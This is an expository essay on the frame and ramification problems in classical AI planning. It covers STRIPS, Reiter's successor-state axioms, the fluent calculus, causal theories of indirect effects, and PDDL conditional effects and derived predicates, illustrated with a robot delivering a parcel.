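The philosopher Pollock, in *Planning Agents*, called the STRIPS representation a "helpful kludge", a clumsy workaround that is good enough for building useful systems. In his view, a rational agent should use general knowledge to work out for itself what its actions will do. For a STRIPS planner, a person does this reasoning in advance and writes the results into the lists, because nobody has given the planner a correct way to do it. The person also has to break general knowledge down into single facts. If an add list contained "the door is open and the lamp is on", a planner that does no inference could not conclude that the door is open.

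Pollock then argues that nobody can write the lists without knowing the task. Feeding a cat makes it slightly heavier. No one would normally list this effect, but it matters if the cat is balanced on a board that will collapse under any extra weight. Since the effects worth listing depend on the problem, he concludes that the modeller must adapt the planner to each new problem. But to know which effects matter, the modeller must already know how the problem will be solved, which makes the planner unnecessary.

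One reply is that a planner needs only a correct model, wherever the model comes from. Lifschitz's theorem supports this by showing that the plans work if the lists are right. The planner is still useful, because the modeller has to know which facts might matter to write the lists, but not which actions to take in which order. For example, a modeller can write the 20 rows for the switches without working out a million steps. A new problem also doesn't always need a new model, as Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp's 360 tasks came from eight domains.

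Those tasks, however, were made to fit their domains. The rest of Pollock's objection stands, because the theorem assumes correct lists and someone has to supply them. If the extra weight of a vase would tip over the trolley that must carry the parcel, the planner can't discover the danger, and the modeller has to add it to the lists. Pollock wanted the planner to pass such questions to a reasoning program as they arise, so that the cat's weight would come up only when the cat was on the board. But that program would have to infer correctly what each action changes and what it leaves alone, so it would need a solution to the frame problem in logic.

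## Successor-state axioms, the same default stated in logic

Ordinary first-order logic can solve the frame problem, provided that the modeller knows every effect of every action. Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, replaced the frame axioms with one *successor-state axiom* per fluent, which states exactly when the fluent is true after any action. In STRIPS, a program outside the logic applies the rule that unlisted facts stay the same. Reiter's axioms turn that rule into a premise that a theorem prover can use.

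### From effect axioms to one axiom per fluent

Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque (2018), in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, explain how to derive the axiom. The modeller begins by collecting all the effect axioms for a fluent F. Everything that makes F true goes into one formula, γ⁺(*a*, *s*), and everything that makes F false goes into another, γ⁻(*a*, *s*). For door-open, γ⁺ is "*a* = open-door" and γ⁻ is "*a* = close-door". The effect axioms then take this form for every action *a* that is possible in *s*:

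- γ⁺(*a*, *s*) → F(do(*a*, *s*))
- γ⁻(*a*, *s*) → ¬F(do(*a*, *s*))

So far nothing prevents the door from opening for some other reason. The modeller therefore adds the *completeness assumption*, that these two formulas cover every way in which F can change:

- ¬F(*s*) ∧ F(do(*a*, *s*)) → γ⁺(*a*, *s*)
- F(*s*) ∧ ¬F(do(*a*, *s*)) → γ⁻(*a*, *s*)

Together, the four formulas are equivalent to a single one, as long as γ⁺ and γ⁻ are never true at once:

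F(do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ γ⁺(*a*, *s*) ∨ (F(*s*) ∧ ¬γ⁻(*a*, *s*))

In words, F is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false. Suppose F is true afterwards. If it was false before, the completeness assumption gives γ⁺. If it was true before, γ⁻ must be false, since otherwise the action would have made F false. Conversely, if γ⁺ holds, the effect axiom makes F true. If F was already true and γ⁻ is false, F stays true, because a true fluent can become false only if γ⁻ holds.

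The STRIPS update rule has the same structure, with the add list in place of γ⁺ and the delete list in place of γ⁻.

The axioms for the door and for the position of the vase are:

- door-open(do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ *a* = open-door ∨ (door-open(*s*) ∧ *a* ≠ close-door)
- vase-in-office(do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ vase-in-office(*s*)

The second is so short because no action in the table lists vase-in-office among its effects, so both γ⁺ and γ⁻ are false.

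Frame axioms now follow as theorems. Substituting lift-parcel for *a* in the door axiom reduces it to door-open(do(lift-parcel, *s*)) ↔ door-open(*s*), which is one of the 47. This step needs *unique-names axioms*, which state that different action names stand for different actions. Without them, "lift-parcel" and "close-door" could be two names for the same action.

The same method settles the Yale shooting problem without non-monotonic logic. Only loading affects whether the gun is loaded, so its axiom is loaded(do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ *a* = load ∨ loaded(*s*). The gun therefore stays loaded during the wait, and the shot kills. The modeller still applies the default, but only once, when writing "if and only if". Anyone who later discovers a new effect has to replace the axiom, because classical logic is monotonic.

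### Counting the axioms again

The parcel world needs seven successor-state axioms, one per fluent, and eight precondition axioms, one per action, for a total of 15. One precondition axiom is Poss(open-door, *s*) ↔ ¬door-open(*s*), where Poss means that the action is possible. The older method needs the same eight precondition axioms plus nine effect axioms and 47 frame axioms, for a total of 64. The household robot with 1,000 fluents would need 1,000 successor-state axioms instead of 100,000 effect and frame axioms.

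The specification also needs unique-names axioms, which state that different names refer to different actions. Eight actions form 28 pairs, but a single convention covers them all.

Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024) report in *Reasoning about Action and Change* that Reiter saw quantification over actions as the key to using fewer axioms. A frame axiom is about one named action, while a successor-state axiom begins, in effect, with "for every action *a*" and names only the actions that change the fluent. The nine changes in the parcel world still appear, spread over five of the seven axioms.

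A fluent that many actions affect will therefore have a long axiom. *A Hierarchical Situation Calculus* raises this as an objection but concedes that no approach seems able to avoid the complexity. In the parcel world, the longest axiom is the one for robot-in-office, which three actions change.

### Explanation closure

Reiter combined two earlier ideas. Edwin Pednault had worked out how to generate frame axioms mechanically from effect axioms, but his method still produced them for each pair of action and fluent. Andrew Haas had proposed axioms that list, for a given change, the actions that could have caused it. Schubert (1990) developed Haas's idea in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* and called it *explanation closure*.

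In Schubert's example, a robot holding an object walks to another place. Under the closure axiom, a robot stops holding an object only by putting it down or dropping it. Walking is neither, so the robot is still holding the object when it arrives. A traditional frame axiom would instead rule out any change in what the robot holds when it walks. That axiom would fail for a robot that can drop things while walking, but the closure axiom would still be true.

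Schubert also used closure axioms to justify the "sleeping dog" strategy of STRIPS, which many had thought was outside ordinary logic. He proved that, for a robot that stays in one place and handles objects, a program can look up the latest recorded value of "holding" and never draw a false conclusion.

He argued that closure axioms need about as much space as the effect axioms, since adding them roughly amounts to changing every "if" to "if and only if". He called this an oversimplification, because sometimes the modeller knows what could cause a change but not whether it will happen. Suppose a robot goes up to one of two adjacent windows. Where it stops determines whether it also ends up next to the other window. A closure axiom can state that the robot comes to be next to a thing only by going up to something not far from it. This rules out many changes but doesn't settle whether the robot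 ends up next to the second window.

A wrong guess could matter a great deal. Schubert asks readers tempted to use a default to imagine that a sniper across the street wants to destroy the robot, and that only the first window has its blinds drawn.

Reiter's axioms don't allow this freedom, but they can be derived mechanically. In a later paper, *Explanation Closure, Action Closure*, Schubert called Reiter's approach "an elegant and useful extension" of his own for cases where the effect axioms are complete.

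### Regressing the parcel goal

A successor-state axiom reduces a question about the situation after an action to a question about the situation before it. *Goal regression* repeats this until the question is only about the initial situation S₀. At each step, the reasoner replaces F(do(*a*, *s*)) with the right-hand side of F's axiom and simplifies. The result is the weakest condition on S₀ that guarantees the goal.

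Let S₁, S₂ and S₃ be the situations after open-door, lift-parcel and carry-parcel-to-office. The axiom for the goal fluent is

parcel-in-office(do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ *a* = carry-parcel-to-office ∨ parcel-in-office(*s*).

When carry-parcel-to-office is the last action, the right-hand side is true whatever the earlier situation was. But the plan works only if each action is possible when it is performed, so the reasoner has to regress the preconditions too.

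| Requirement | Reason for the result | Condition on S₀ |
|---|---|---|
| parcel in office in S₃ | carrying makes it true | none |
| parcel held in S₂ | lifting makes it true | none |
| door open in S₂ | lifting leaves it open, opening makes it true | none |
| robot in store in S₂ | neither lifting nor opening changes it | robot in store |
| hands empty in S₁ | opening does not change it | hands empty |
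| robot and parcel in store in S₁ | opening changes neither | robot and parcel in store |
| door closed in S₀ | already about S₀ | door closed |

The plan is therefore guaranteed to reach the goal if, at the start, the door is closed, the robot's hands are empty, and both the robot and the parcel are in the store. The initial state meets all four conditions. The other three fluents can take any value, so the plan works from 2³ = 8 of the 128 states. Under these axioms, it does not matter whether the lamp is on or where the vase is.

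The second half of Reiter's title refers to a proof that this procedure always gives the right answer. Let *D* be the whole theory, *D*₀ the description of the initial situation and *D*ᵤₙₐ the unique-names axioms. As stated in *Logic, Probability and Action* (2020), *D* implies a statement about a later situation exactly when *D*₀ and *D*ᵤₙₐ alone imply the regressed statement. A theorem prover can then reason about S₀ only, without the axioms about change.

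The regressed statement may be very long, however. In the parcel world, each axiom has at most one fluent on its right-hand side, so the formulas never grow. Axioms in other domains can mention several fluents, and the reasoner has to replace each of them at the next step. If the number of mentions doubles each time, 20 actions turn one mention into more than a million. For long-running robots, some researchers therefore prefer *progression*, which updates the description of the world after each action, as STRIPS does.

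### What the logical form adds to the lists

In a logical theory a missing fact is unknown, whereas in STRIPS it is false. Suppose nobody knows whether the door is open at the start. The theory doesn't prove that the three-step plan works, because regression yields the condition "door closed", which the theory doesn't imply. It also doesn't prove that the shorter plan of lifting and carrying works, because that plan needs an open door. One of the two plans must work, and the theory correctly leaves open which one.

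Some conclusions don't depend on the missing fact. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues consider a switch that someone flips twice. Regressing "the switch is up" through both flips gives "the switch is up in S₀", so the switch ends in its initial position, even if nobody knows what that position was.

Quantifiers let one axiom cover any number of objects. In an example that Bacchus and colleagues use, an object is broken after an action if and only if one of the following is true:

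- The action was a robot dropping it, and it was fragile.
- The action was exploding a bomb next to it.
- It was already broken, and the action was not a robot repairing it.

The modeller does not need to know which objects exist or how many are near the bomb. With a plain add list, the modeller would have to name every object that breaks.

We can also use logic to prove things about all plans at once. The axiom for the lamp is lamp-on(do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ lamp-on(*s*), and the lamp is off in S₀. Reiter's theories include general axioms by which every situation results from S₀ through finitely many actions. By induction, the lamp is off in every situation, so no plan can switch it on. Without such a proof, a planner would have to search every state it can reach to rule out a plan.

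### Carrying facts forward one at a time

*From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) divides the frame problem into two. The *representational* frame problem is the effort of writing down what actions leave unchanged, and successor-state axioms solve it. They don't solve the *inferential* frame problem, which is the computing time needed to work out what stays unchanged.

In Thielscher's murder mystery example, a nephew pours milk into his aunt's tea, and she drinks it and dies of poisoning. To infer that poisoned tea would have killed her, a reasoner must first show that she was still alive after the nephew poured the milk. One instance of the axiom for being alive does this, but every other fact the proof needs requires its own instance for each action in between. In the parcel plan, fully describing S₃ still takes all 17 inferences that only confirm that a fact has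 not changed, each now from a successor-state axiom.

One solution is to write an axiom for each action, instead of each fluent, that states everything true after the action. A single application then gives the whole next state. Thielscher points out that this works only if the reasoner has a complete description of the initial state, so the approach loses the advantage over STRIPS.

He solves this in the *fluent calculus*, which treats an entire state as a single term. The symbol ∘ joins the fluents that are true, and a variable can stand for the part that nobody knows. A *state update axiom* then describes how an action changes the term:

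- State(do(carry-parcel-to-office, *s*)) = State(*s*) ∘ robot-in-office ∘ parcel-in-office, if neither fluent was true in *s*
- State(do(close-door, *s*)) ∘ door-open = State(*s*), if the door was open in *s*

The second equation removes a fluent by requiring that the new state plus door-open equal the old state. This works only if adding a fluent to a state that already contains it produces a different state. Otherwise a state in which the door is still open would also satisfy the equation.

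Suppose the vase is on the parcel at the start and the four conditions from the regression hold, but nobody knows about the lamp. The initial state is vase-on-parcel ∘ *z*, where *z* is the unknown rest. After the three actions, the state is

vase-on-parcel ∘ *z* ∘ door-open ∘ holding-parcel ∘ robot-in-office ∘ parcel-in-office.

Everything in *z* persists through all three actions without any inference about it. This is as efficient as the STRIPS update but does not need the closed-world assumption.

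Thielscher gives a mechanical procedure for turning effect axioms into state update axioms and proves that the result agrees with Reiter's. The procedure needs a separate axiom for each combination of effects an action may have, so in the worst case the number of axioms grows exponentially. He considers this acceptable because most actions have few effects. He also excludes actions with no fixed limit on their effects, such as a bomb that destroys everything nearby. A state update axiom can still describe the explosion, but the reasoner has to work out what it destroys, and the axiom no longer saves work at that step.

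### Why the solution works only sometimes

Reiter's full title includes the phrase "a simple solution (sometimes)". One restriction is that actions must be deterministic. A successor-state axiom gives each fluent exactly one value after an action, so it cannot represent a parcel that may or may not slip out of the gripper. Bacchus and colleagues handle this by treating an uncertain action as one of several deterministic actions, without the robot knowing which. When a robot chooses to move forward by *x* metres, the action that happens is advance(*x*, *y*), where *y* is the distance it actually covers, which it does not control. A conclusion then counts as proved only if it is true for every possible *y*.

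The completeness assumption also fails if fluents can change without the robot acting. De Giacomo and Levesque generalise Reiter's solution by attaching a condition to each axiom, and the axiom applies only when the condition is true. In their example, a warning light can come on at any time, but only the robot can turn it off. The light's axiom therefore applies only if the light was already on or the robot is turning it off, and otherwise the robot has to check whether the light is on.

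Even a robot working alone depends on a modeller who knows all the effects of its actions. Regressing vase-in-office through the parcel plan gives vase-in-office(S₀), which is false. The theory therefore validly proves that the vase is still in the store after the delivery, the same false conclusion that STRIPS computes.

A modeller writing out all 47 frame axioms would have to state that carrying the parcel leaves the vase where it is, and might notice the mistake. The successor-state axiom implies the same thing without anyone writing it down. *A Hierarchical Situation Calculus* makes a related complaint, that such axioms are compact but unintuitive and that one would presumably justify them by going back to the frame axioms.

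The remaining restriction rules out state constraints, which are laws that hold in every state. Bacchus and colleagues explain that such laws can contain hidden effect axioms, and McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, adds that they can impose further preconditions. Suppose the modeller tries to correct the mistake about the vase by adding the law that a vase on a parcel is in the same room as the parcel. After the delivery, the law implies that the vase is in the office, while the successor-state axiom implies that it is still in the store. The theory is now inconsistent, so it implies every statement, including that the lamp is on.

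## The ramification problem, or the indirect effects of actions

When the robot carries the parcel to the office, the vase standing on it goes too, but both STRIPS and the successor-state axioms leave it in the store. The vase's move is a *ramification*, an indirect effect that follows from a general law. Here the law is the state constraint that an object is in the same room as whatever it stands on. For the vase it reads:

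vase-on-parcel → (vase-in-office ↔ parcel-in-office)

Adding the law doesn't correct the prediction. The law contradicts the successor-state axiom for vase-in-office, because the modeller wrote persistence into that axiom without exceptions. In STRIPS, the law doesn't affect the next state, because the update rule uses only the add and delete lists.

### Writing the indirect effects into the lists

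The modeller could instead write two versions of carry-parcel-to-office, one for a parcel with the vase on it and one for a parcel without. This is manageable for one vase, but if ten different things might be on the parcel, plain STRIPS needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, one for each combination. Thielscher (1997) makes a similar count in *Ramification and Causality* for a switch that belongs to *n* sub-circuits, each with a second switch and a bulb of its own. Describing every effect of toggling the shared switch takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ action descriptions. A new law can also force the modeller to rewrite all the existing descriptions.

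Indirect effects can have further effects. In Thielscher's example, someone flips a switch and a light goes out. A person in the dark room runs into a chair, which falls into a television set, and the imploding set triggers the fire alarm. The modeller has to decide how many of these events to treat as part of flipping the switch. As an informal guide, Thielscher suggests that one step should cover everything that happens until someone could intervene, for example by catching the chair.

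### Minimal change under constraints

In 1988 Matthew Ginsberg and David Smith proposed listing only an action's direct effects and deriving the indirect ones from the constraints. A possible next state must contain the direct effects, satisfy all constraints and stay as close as possible to the old state. A state is as close as possible if no other candidate changes only a proper subset of the fluents it changes. Keeping fluents unchanged is therefore only a preference, which a constraint can override without contradiction.

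For the parcel, this gives two possible next states. In one, the vase travels with the parcel, so vase-in-office becomes true. In the other, the vase slips off and stays in the store, so vase-on-parcel becomes false. Each state has one change beyond the direct effects, and neither set of changes contains the other. The modeller can no longer derive the false conclusion that the vase is in the store on a parcel in the office, but can't derive where the vase is either.

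*Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* (Lin, 1995) gives the standard example of this failure, a suitcase with two latches that springs open as soon as both are up. Its constraint is therefore latch-1-up ∧ latch-2-up → open. At the start, latch 1 is up, latch 2 is down and the suitcase is closed. Someone then lifts latch 2.

| | Latch 1 | Latch 2 | Suitcase | Indirect effect |
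|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected state | up | up | open | the suitcase opens |
| Other minimal state | down | up | closed | latch 1 snaps shut |

The problem grows with the number of latches. If a suitcase has *n* latches and all but one are up, lifting the last one has *n* minimal outcomes. The suitcase opens in one of them, and in each of the other *n* − 1 a different latch snaps shut.

McIlraith found the same problem in a model of a power plant's water supply. One of its laws is that if the power supply and the pump are working normally and the pump is on, water enters the header, which feeds the boiler. Under a similar policy of minimal change, switching on the pump has three possible results: water enters the header, the pump fails, or the power supply fails. A planner that needs a guaranteed result could not use the pump to fill the header.

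### Why a constraint is too weak

The suitcase law is logically equivalent to the statement that if latch 2 is up and the suitcase is closed, then latch 1 is down. Anyone who sees a closed suitcase with latch 2 up can therefore safely conclude that latch 1 is down. It doesn't follow that lifting latch 2 pushes latch 1 down, but minimal change doesn't distinguish between the evidential and causal readings of the law.

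A different measure of closeness cannot fix this in general, because two devices can obey the same constraint and behave differently. A second suitcase could have no spring but a hidden rod that, while the lid is closed, pushes each latch down when the other comes up. This suitcase, too, is never closed with both latches up. If someone lifts latch 2 in the situation above, Lin's suitcase opens, but on the second one latch 1 goes down. A method given only the constraint and the starting state must make the same prediction for both, so it will be wrong about one. Lin concludes that constraints about truth values alone are "not strong enough" and that the modeller must represent causation explicitly.

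Before researchers turned to causation, some had tried ranking the fluents. If the latches are *primary* and the lid is *secondary*, and changes to secondary fluents are preferable, then the suitcase opens as expected. Thielscher's counterexample is a circuit in which one switch needs both ranks:

- A lamp is on exactly when switch 1 is up and switch 2 is closed.
- A relay is active exactly when switch 1 is down and switch 3 is closed.
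- An active relay pulls switch 2 open.

Initially, switch 1 is down, switch 2 is closed and switch 3 is open. Closing switch 3 should activate the relay, which then opens switch 2. But switch 2 has to be primary, since otherwise moving switch 1 up might open switch 2 instead of lighting the lamp. With switches 1 and 2 both primary, closing switch 3 has a second minimal outcome, in which switch 1 moves up, the relay stays inactive and the lamp lights. Thielscher concedes that a third rank would repair this example. To assign the ranks, however, the modeller must already have worked out how effects spread through the whole circuit, which the constraints were meant to make unnecessary.

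### Lin's Caused predicate

Lin added a predicate Caused(*p*, *v*, *s*) to the situation calculus. It means that something, which the modeller need not specify, causes fluent *p* to have the truth value *v* in situation *s*. The suitcase law becomes:

latch-1-up(*s*) ∧ latch-2-up(*s*) → Caused(open, true, *s*)

This formula also has an equivalent reversed form: if nothing causes the suitcase to be open, at least one latch is down. The reversed form is harmless because it provides no cause for a latch to move. The same predicate covers direct effects, as when loading a gun causes it to be loaded.

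The theory also needs axioms that connect causes with facts. A fluent has whatever value it is caused to have, and if nothing causes its value after an action, it keeps its old one. Circumscription then minimises Caused using only the direct effects and the causal laws, much as Sandewall's method minimises occlusion before applying persistence.

In the suitcase example, lifting latch 2 causes that latch to be up. No axiom supplies a cause for latch 1 to be down, so minimisation rules out such a cause, and with it the state in which latch 1 snaps shut. Latch 1 therefore stays up by persistence. Both latches are now up, which causes the suitcase to be open.

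McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, achieved much the same with one-way rules and a test for proposed next states. Every fact in the proposed state must be a direct effect, an unchanged fact from the old state, or a consequence of these under the rules. The state with the open suitcase passes because latch 1 is still up, the action lifted latch 2, and the rule "both latches up ⇒ open" implies that the suitcase is open. The other state fails because no rule yields "latch 1 down". Giunchiglia, Lee and colleagues report in *Causal Laws and Multi-Valued Fluents* (2001) that research on causal theories of this kind led to the Causal Calculator, an automated system for planning and reasoning about actions.

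### Thielscher's causal relationships

Thielscher keeps the ordinary update rule but treats its result as an intermediate state. He then corrects this state with *causal relationships* of the form "ε causes ρ if Φ", where ε and ρ are changes and Φ is a condition. In the vase example, the relationship is "parcel-in-office causes vase-in-office if vase-on-parcel".

A relationship is applicable if its cause is among the effects recorded so far, its condition is true and its result is not yet true. The reasoner applies one relationship at a time and adds each result to that record. A state that satisfies all constraints is a possible next state.

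Suppose there is also a flower in the vase, with a law that the two are always in the same room. Carrying the parcel then takes three steps:

| Step | New effects |
|---|---|
| Apply the direct effects | robot-in-office, parcel-in-office |
| parcel-in-office causes vase-in-office if vase-on-parcel | vase-in-office |
| vase-in-office causes flower-in-office if flower-in-vase | flower-in-office |

The modeller never had to state that carrying the parcel moves the flower.

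The record of effects is necessary because the intermediate state alone may not determine what happens next. In Thielscher's example, two switches are joined by a spring so that they can't both be closed. Closing either switch while the other is closed gives the same intermediate state, in which both are closed. The switch that was already closed should then spring open, but only the record shows which switch someone has just closed.

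Thielscher generates the relationships from the constraints and *influence information*, so the modeller doesn't have to write them by hand. Influence information is a list of pairs (*f*, *g*) in which a change in fluent *f* may directly affect fluent *g*. While the vase is on the parcel, the vase law rules out two combinations, the vase in the office without the parcel and the parcel in the office without the vase. In either case, a change in any of the three fluents could have produced the violation, and a change in either of the other two could repair it, which gives six candidate relationships per combination, or twelve in all. If the influence information contains only the pair (parcel-in-office, vase-in-office), two remain: when the parcel enters or leaves the office, a vase standing on it does the same.

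In the example with *n* sub-circuits, the procedure generates 4*n* relationships, so ten sub-circuits need 40, compared with 2,048 action descriptions. New constraints add relationships without changing the old ones. Complicated constraints can still produce exponentially many relationships, but if each constraint involves only a few fluents, the total grows only in proportion to the number of fluents.

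Thielscher also argues that minimal change can exclude possible outcomes. In another of his circuits, closing a switch completes the circuit of a lamp and also activates a relay, which then breaks that circuit. The lamp may flash briefly, and a light detector may register the flash and stay on. The final state with the detector on contains every change in the state with it off, plus one more. Minimal change therefore excludes it, and a reasoner would wrongly conclude that the detector stays off. McCain and Turner's test excludes it too, because the lamp is off in the final state and nothing there explains the detector's change. Thielscher's method finds both outcomes, since the relationship for the detector can be applied while the lamp is still on. However, the action then has two possible results, which classical planning doesn't allow.

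### Compiling constraints into successor-state axioms

Lin's and Thielscher's methods both require extra reasoning after each action. McIlraith does this work in advance, by compiling the constraints into successor-state axioms. She reads each implication as causal, from left to right, so a law can only change the fluent on its right-hand side. The modeller therefore has to write the vase law with the vase's position on the right:

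- vase-on-parcel(*s*) ∧ parcel-in-office(*s*) → vase-in-office(*s*)
- vase-on-parcel(*s*) ∧ ¬parcel-in-office(*s*) → ¬vase-in-office(*s*)

For each fluent, the procedure collects the effect axioms and laws that have it on the right, and assumes that they cover every way in which the fluent can change. This is Reiter's completeness assumption, extended to indirect effects. With *s*′ for do(*a*, *s*), it gives:

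vase-in-office(*s*′) ↔ (vase-on-parcel(*s*′) ∧ parcel-in-office(*s*′)) ∨ (vase-in-office(*s*) ∧ ¬(vase-on-parcel(*s*′) ∧ ¬parcel-in-office(*s*′)))

The right-hand side still mentions the situation after the action. Regression removes these mentions by replacing vase-on-parcel(*s*′) and parcel-in-office(*s*′) with the right-hand sides of their own axioms. If the law was true in *s*, the result simplifies to:

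vase-in-office(do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ (*a* = carry-parcel-to-office ∧ vase-on-parcel(*s*)) ∨ vase-in-office(*s*)

The vase is in the office after an action if and only if the robot has just carried the parcel there with the vase on it, or the vase was already there. For the three-step plan, the question now regresses to whether the vase was on the parcel in S₀. It was, so the theory implies that the vase ends up in the office.

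The replacement works only if it terminates, so McIlraith requires that the modeller can arrange the fluents in layers, with each fluent depending only on fluents in lower layers. The vase law meets this requirement because the vase's position depends on the parcel's and not the other way round. The switches joined by a spring can't be layered, because each depends on the other.

Cycles also make the completeness assumption too weak. Thielscher shows this for an earlier method by Charles Elkan, which likewise defines causes with "if and only if". For two meshed gears, an axiom might state that an action causes one to turn if and only if it causes the other to turn. This axiom allows switching on a lamp to start both gears, since each gear's turning would count as the cause of the other's. Lin and Soutchanski later showed in *Causal Theories of Actions Revisited* (2011) that compilation is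 sometimes possible despite such cycles.

Layered theories seem to McIlraith to be quite common in descriptions of industrial equipment without feedback loops, though she makes no definite claim about how common they are. She also considers the completeness assumption reasonable there, because the number of components is fixed and the environment is controlled. Both points are less certain for a household where people put vases on parcels.

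Compiled axioms can become very long. In the power plant, only stopping the siphon directly affects whether water enters the header, yet the compiled axiom for that fluent includes ten actions, among them repairing the pump and a power failure. When this is a problem, McIlraith recommends stopping before the regression and using the intermediate axioms. Lin (2003), in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, goes further and compiles to STRIPS-like action descriptions. Planning languages handle indirect effects with conditional effects and derived predicates.

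### The direction of causation

All these methods need the modeller to supply the direction of causation, whether as a Caused statement, a one-way rule, a list of influences or the choice of what to write on the right of an arrow. In McIlraith's method, the wording of a law can decide whether it has indirect effects. McIlraith (1997), in *Representing Actions and State Constraints in Model-Based Diagnosis*, notes that laws with indirect effects often have the form of an implication, while laws that forbid actions often have the form "not both". The two forms can be logically equivalent, as with "if both latches are up, the suitcase is open" and "the suitcase is never closed with both latches up". She offers rules of thumb from experience for sorting the laws, but no provably correct way to do it automatically.

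The direction of an influence doesn't always match the direction of physical causation. Thielscher considers a lamp that either of two switches can turn on, and a modeller who includes an action called turn-on-light. Physically, the switches control the lamp. But if the action's direct effect is to turn on the lamp, one of the switches must have moved as an indirect effect, so the modeller has to add influences from the lamp to the switches. Thielscher admits that not everyone will share this intuition.

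In the parcel world, the same law gives four different predictions under Thielscher's method, depending on the influences the modeller lists:

| A change in the parcel's room may affect | Result of carrying the parcel with the vase on it |
|---|---|
| the vase's room | the vase travels to the office |
| whether the vase is on the parcel | the vase slips off and stays in the store |
| both | either of these |
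| neither | the action is impossible |

In the last case, the law works as a hidden precondition, so the planner has to add set-vase-aside to the plan. This makes the law part of the qualification problem. The law is true in every resulting state in the table, so checking states against it won't reveal a wrong choice. The modeller has to know whether this vase will stay on this parcel when the robot starts to move.

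## Conditional effects and derived predicates in planning languages

Suppose the modeller has decided that the vase stays on the parcel while the robot carries the parcel. In PDDL, the modeller can then use a second carrying action, a conditional effect or a derived predicate to get the vase into the office. All three give the right answer for a single vase, but they differ in how much the modeller has to write when there are more objects and in how many planners can handle the result.

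### A second carrying action

The first way needs only STRIPS with negative preconditions. The author adds an action for carrying the parcel with the vase on it:

```
(:action carry-parcel-with-vase
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (holding-parcel) (door-open)
                     (not (robot-in-office)) (vase-on-parcel))
  :effect (and (robot-in-office) (parcel-in-office)
               (vase-in-office)))
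```

The original action, carry-parcel-to-office, now needs the precondition (not (vase-on-parcel)). If the author forgets it, both actions are applicable while the vase is on the parcel, and the planner can choose the original, which leaves the vase in the store. This approach needs 1,024 versions of the action for ten objects.

### Conditional effects

A *conditional effect* occurs only if a stated condition holds when the robot performs the action. With conditional effects, one carrying action is enough, and only its effects change:

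```
  :effect (and (robot-in-office) (parcel-in-office)
               (when (vase-on-parcel) (vase-in-office)))
```

PDDL took conditional effects from ADL, which Pednault (1989) described in *ADL: Exploring the Middle Ground Between STRIPS and the Situation Calculus*. In his best-known example, moving a briefcase also moves everything inside it. *On the Relative Expressiveness of ADL and Golog* points out that planning researchers now use "ADL" for a part of PDDL that differs somewhat from Pednault's language.

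*On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (Nebel, 2000) defines the next state in two steps. The planner first collects every effect whose condition is true in the current state, then removes and adds fluents as in STRIPS. If the collected effects contradict each other, the action is impossible, whereas under the STRIPS rule the addition would override the removal. For the vase, the result agrees with McIlraith's compiled successor-state axiom. An author who prefers to write the general law can leave the compilation to a system like Lin's.

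Because the planner checks all conditions in the old state, one conditional effect can't trigger another within the same action. Suppose there is a flower in the vase, and the author adds (when (vase-in-office) (flower-in-office)). The vase is still in the store when the planner checks this condition, so the flower stays behind. The author has to trace the chain back to the parcel and write:

```
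(when (and (vase-on-parcel) (flower-in-vase)) (flower-in-office))
```

### A stack of *n* objects

ADL also has quantifiers, so one effect can cover many objects. Let (on ?x ?y) mean that *x* stands directly on *y*, and (in ?x ?r) that *x* is in room *r*. The following effect moves everything on the parcel to the office:

```
(forall (?x)
  (when (on ?x parcel)
        (and (in ?x office) (not (in ?x store)))))
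```

This replaces the 1,024 actions for ten objects, provided that they all stand directly on the parcel. If a tray is on the parcel and the vase is on the tray, the tray moves but the vase stays in the store. The author can extend the condition to a second level:

```
(or (on ?x parcel)
    (exists (?y) (and (on ?x ?y) (on ?y parcel))))
```

A third level needs another nested quantifier, and a stack of *n* objects on the parcel needs *n* levels. The formula stays fairly short, but the author has to know *n* when writing the domain file, even though many tasks are supposed to share that file. By a standard theorem of logic, no single first-order formula works for stacks of every height.

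Without quantifiers, the condition can also become very long. If ten objects can stand on the parcel in any order, 986,410 chains could connect a given object to the parcel, and a condition that lists them needs a case for each.

An author can avoid this by storing (above ?x ?y) as an ordinary fluent, but then every action that stacks or unstacks anything must update it correctly.

### Rules instead of effects

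A *derived predicate* is a fluent that no action sets directly and that the planner computes from other fluents by rules called *axioms*. For the stack, one rule is enough:

```
(:derived (in ?x ?r)
  (or (placed-in ?x ?r)
      (exists (?y) (and (on ?x ?y) (in ?y ?r)))))
```

An object is in a room if someone placed it there or if it stands on something in that room. The rule is recursive, since "in" also appears in its condition, and so it covers stacks of any height. The predicate placed-in is *basic*, meaning that actions set it directly. The carrying action now changes only the robot's and the parcel's own positions:

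```
  :effect (and (robot-in-office)
               (placed-in parcel office)
               (not (placed-in parcel store)))
```

To compute the derived facts of a state, the planner assumes that they are all false and applies the rules until nothing new appears. With a tray on the parcel and the vase on the tray, the state after the delivery takes four rounds:

| Round | New fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | (in parcel office) |
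| 2 | (in tray office) |
| 3 | (in vase office) |
| 4 | none |

The first version of PDDL, in 1998, had rules for derived predicates, but no competition used them. According to Grundke and Röger's *PDDL Axioms Are Equivalent to Least Fixed Point Logic* (2025), PDDL 2.1 dropped them in 2003 because their meaning was unclear. Edelkamp and Hoffmann's *PDDL2.2* brought them back for the 2004 competition with a definite meaning: a derived fact is true if and only if the rules derive it.

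*In Defense of PDDL Axioms* (Thiébaux, Hoffmann and Nebel, 2005) gives the full semantics of derived predicates. They may appear in preconditions, goals and the conditions of effects, but not in the initial state or as effects. The planner recomputes them in every state.

Negation can make the result depend on the order in which the planner applies the rules. Suppose one rule makes *p* true if *q* is false, and another makes *q* true if *p* is false. Both start out false, so whichever rule the planner applies first blocks the other. Thiébaux and colleagues therefore require *stratified* rules. It must be possible to arrange the derived predicates in layers so that a rule uses "not" only with basic predicates or with derived ones from lower layers. The planner finishes each layer before starting the next, so the result is always the same.

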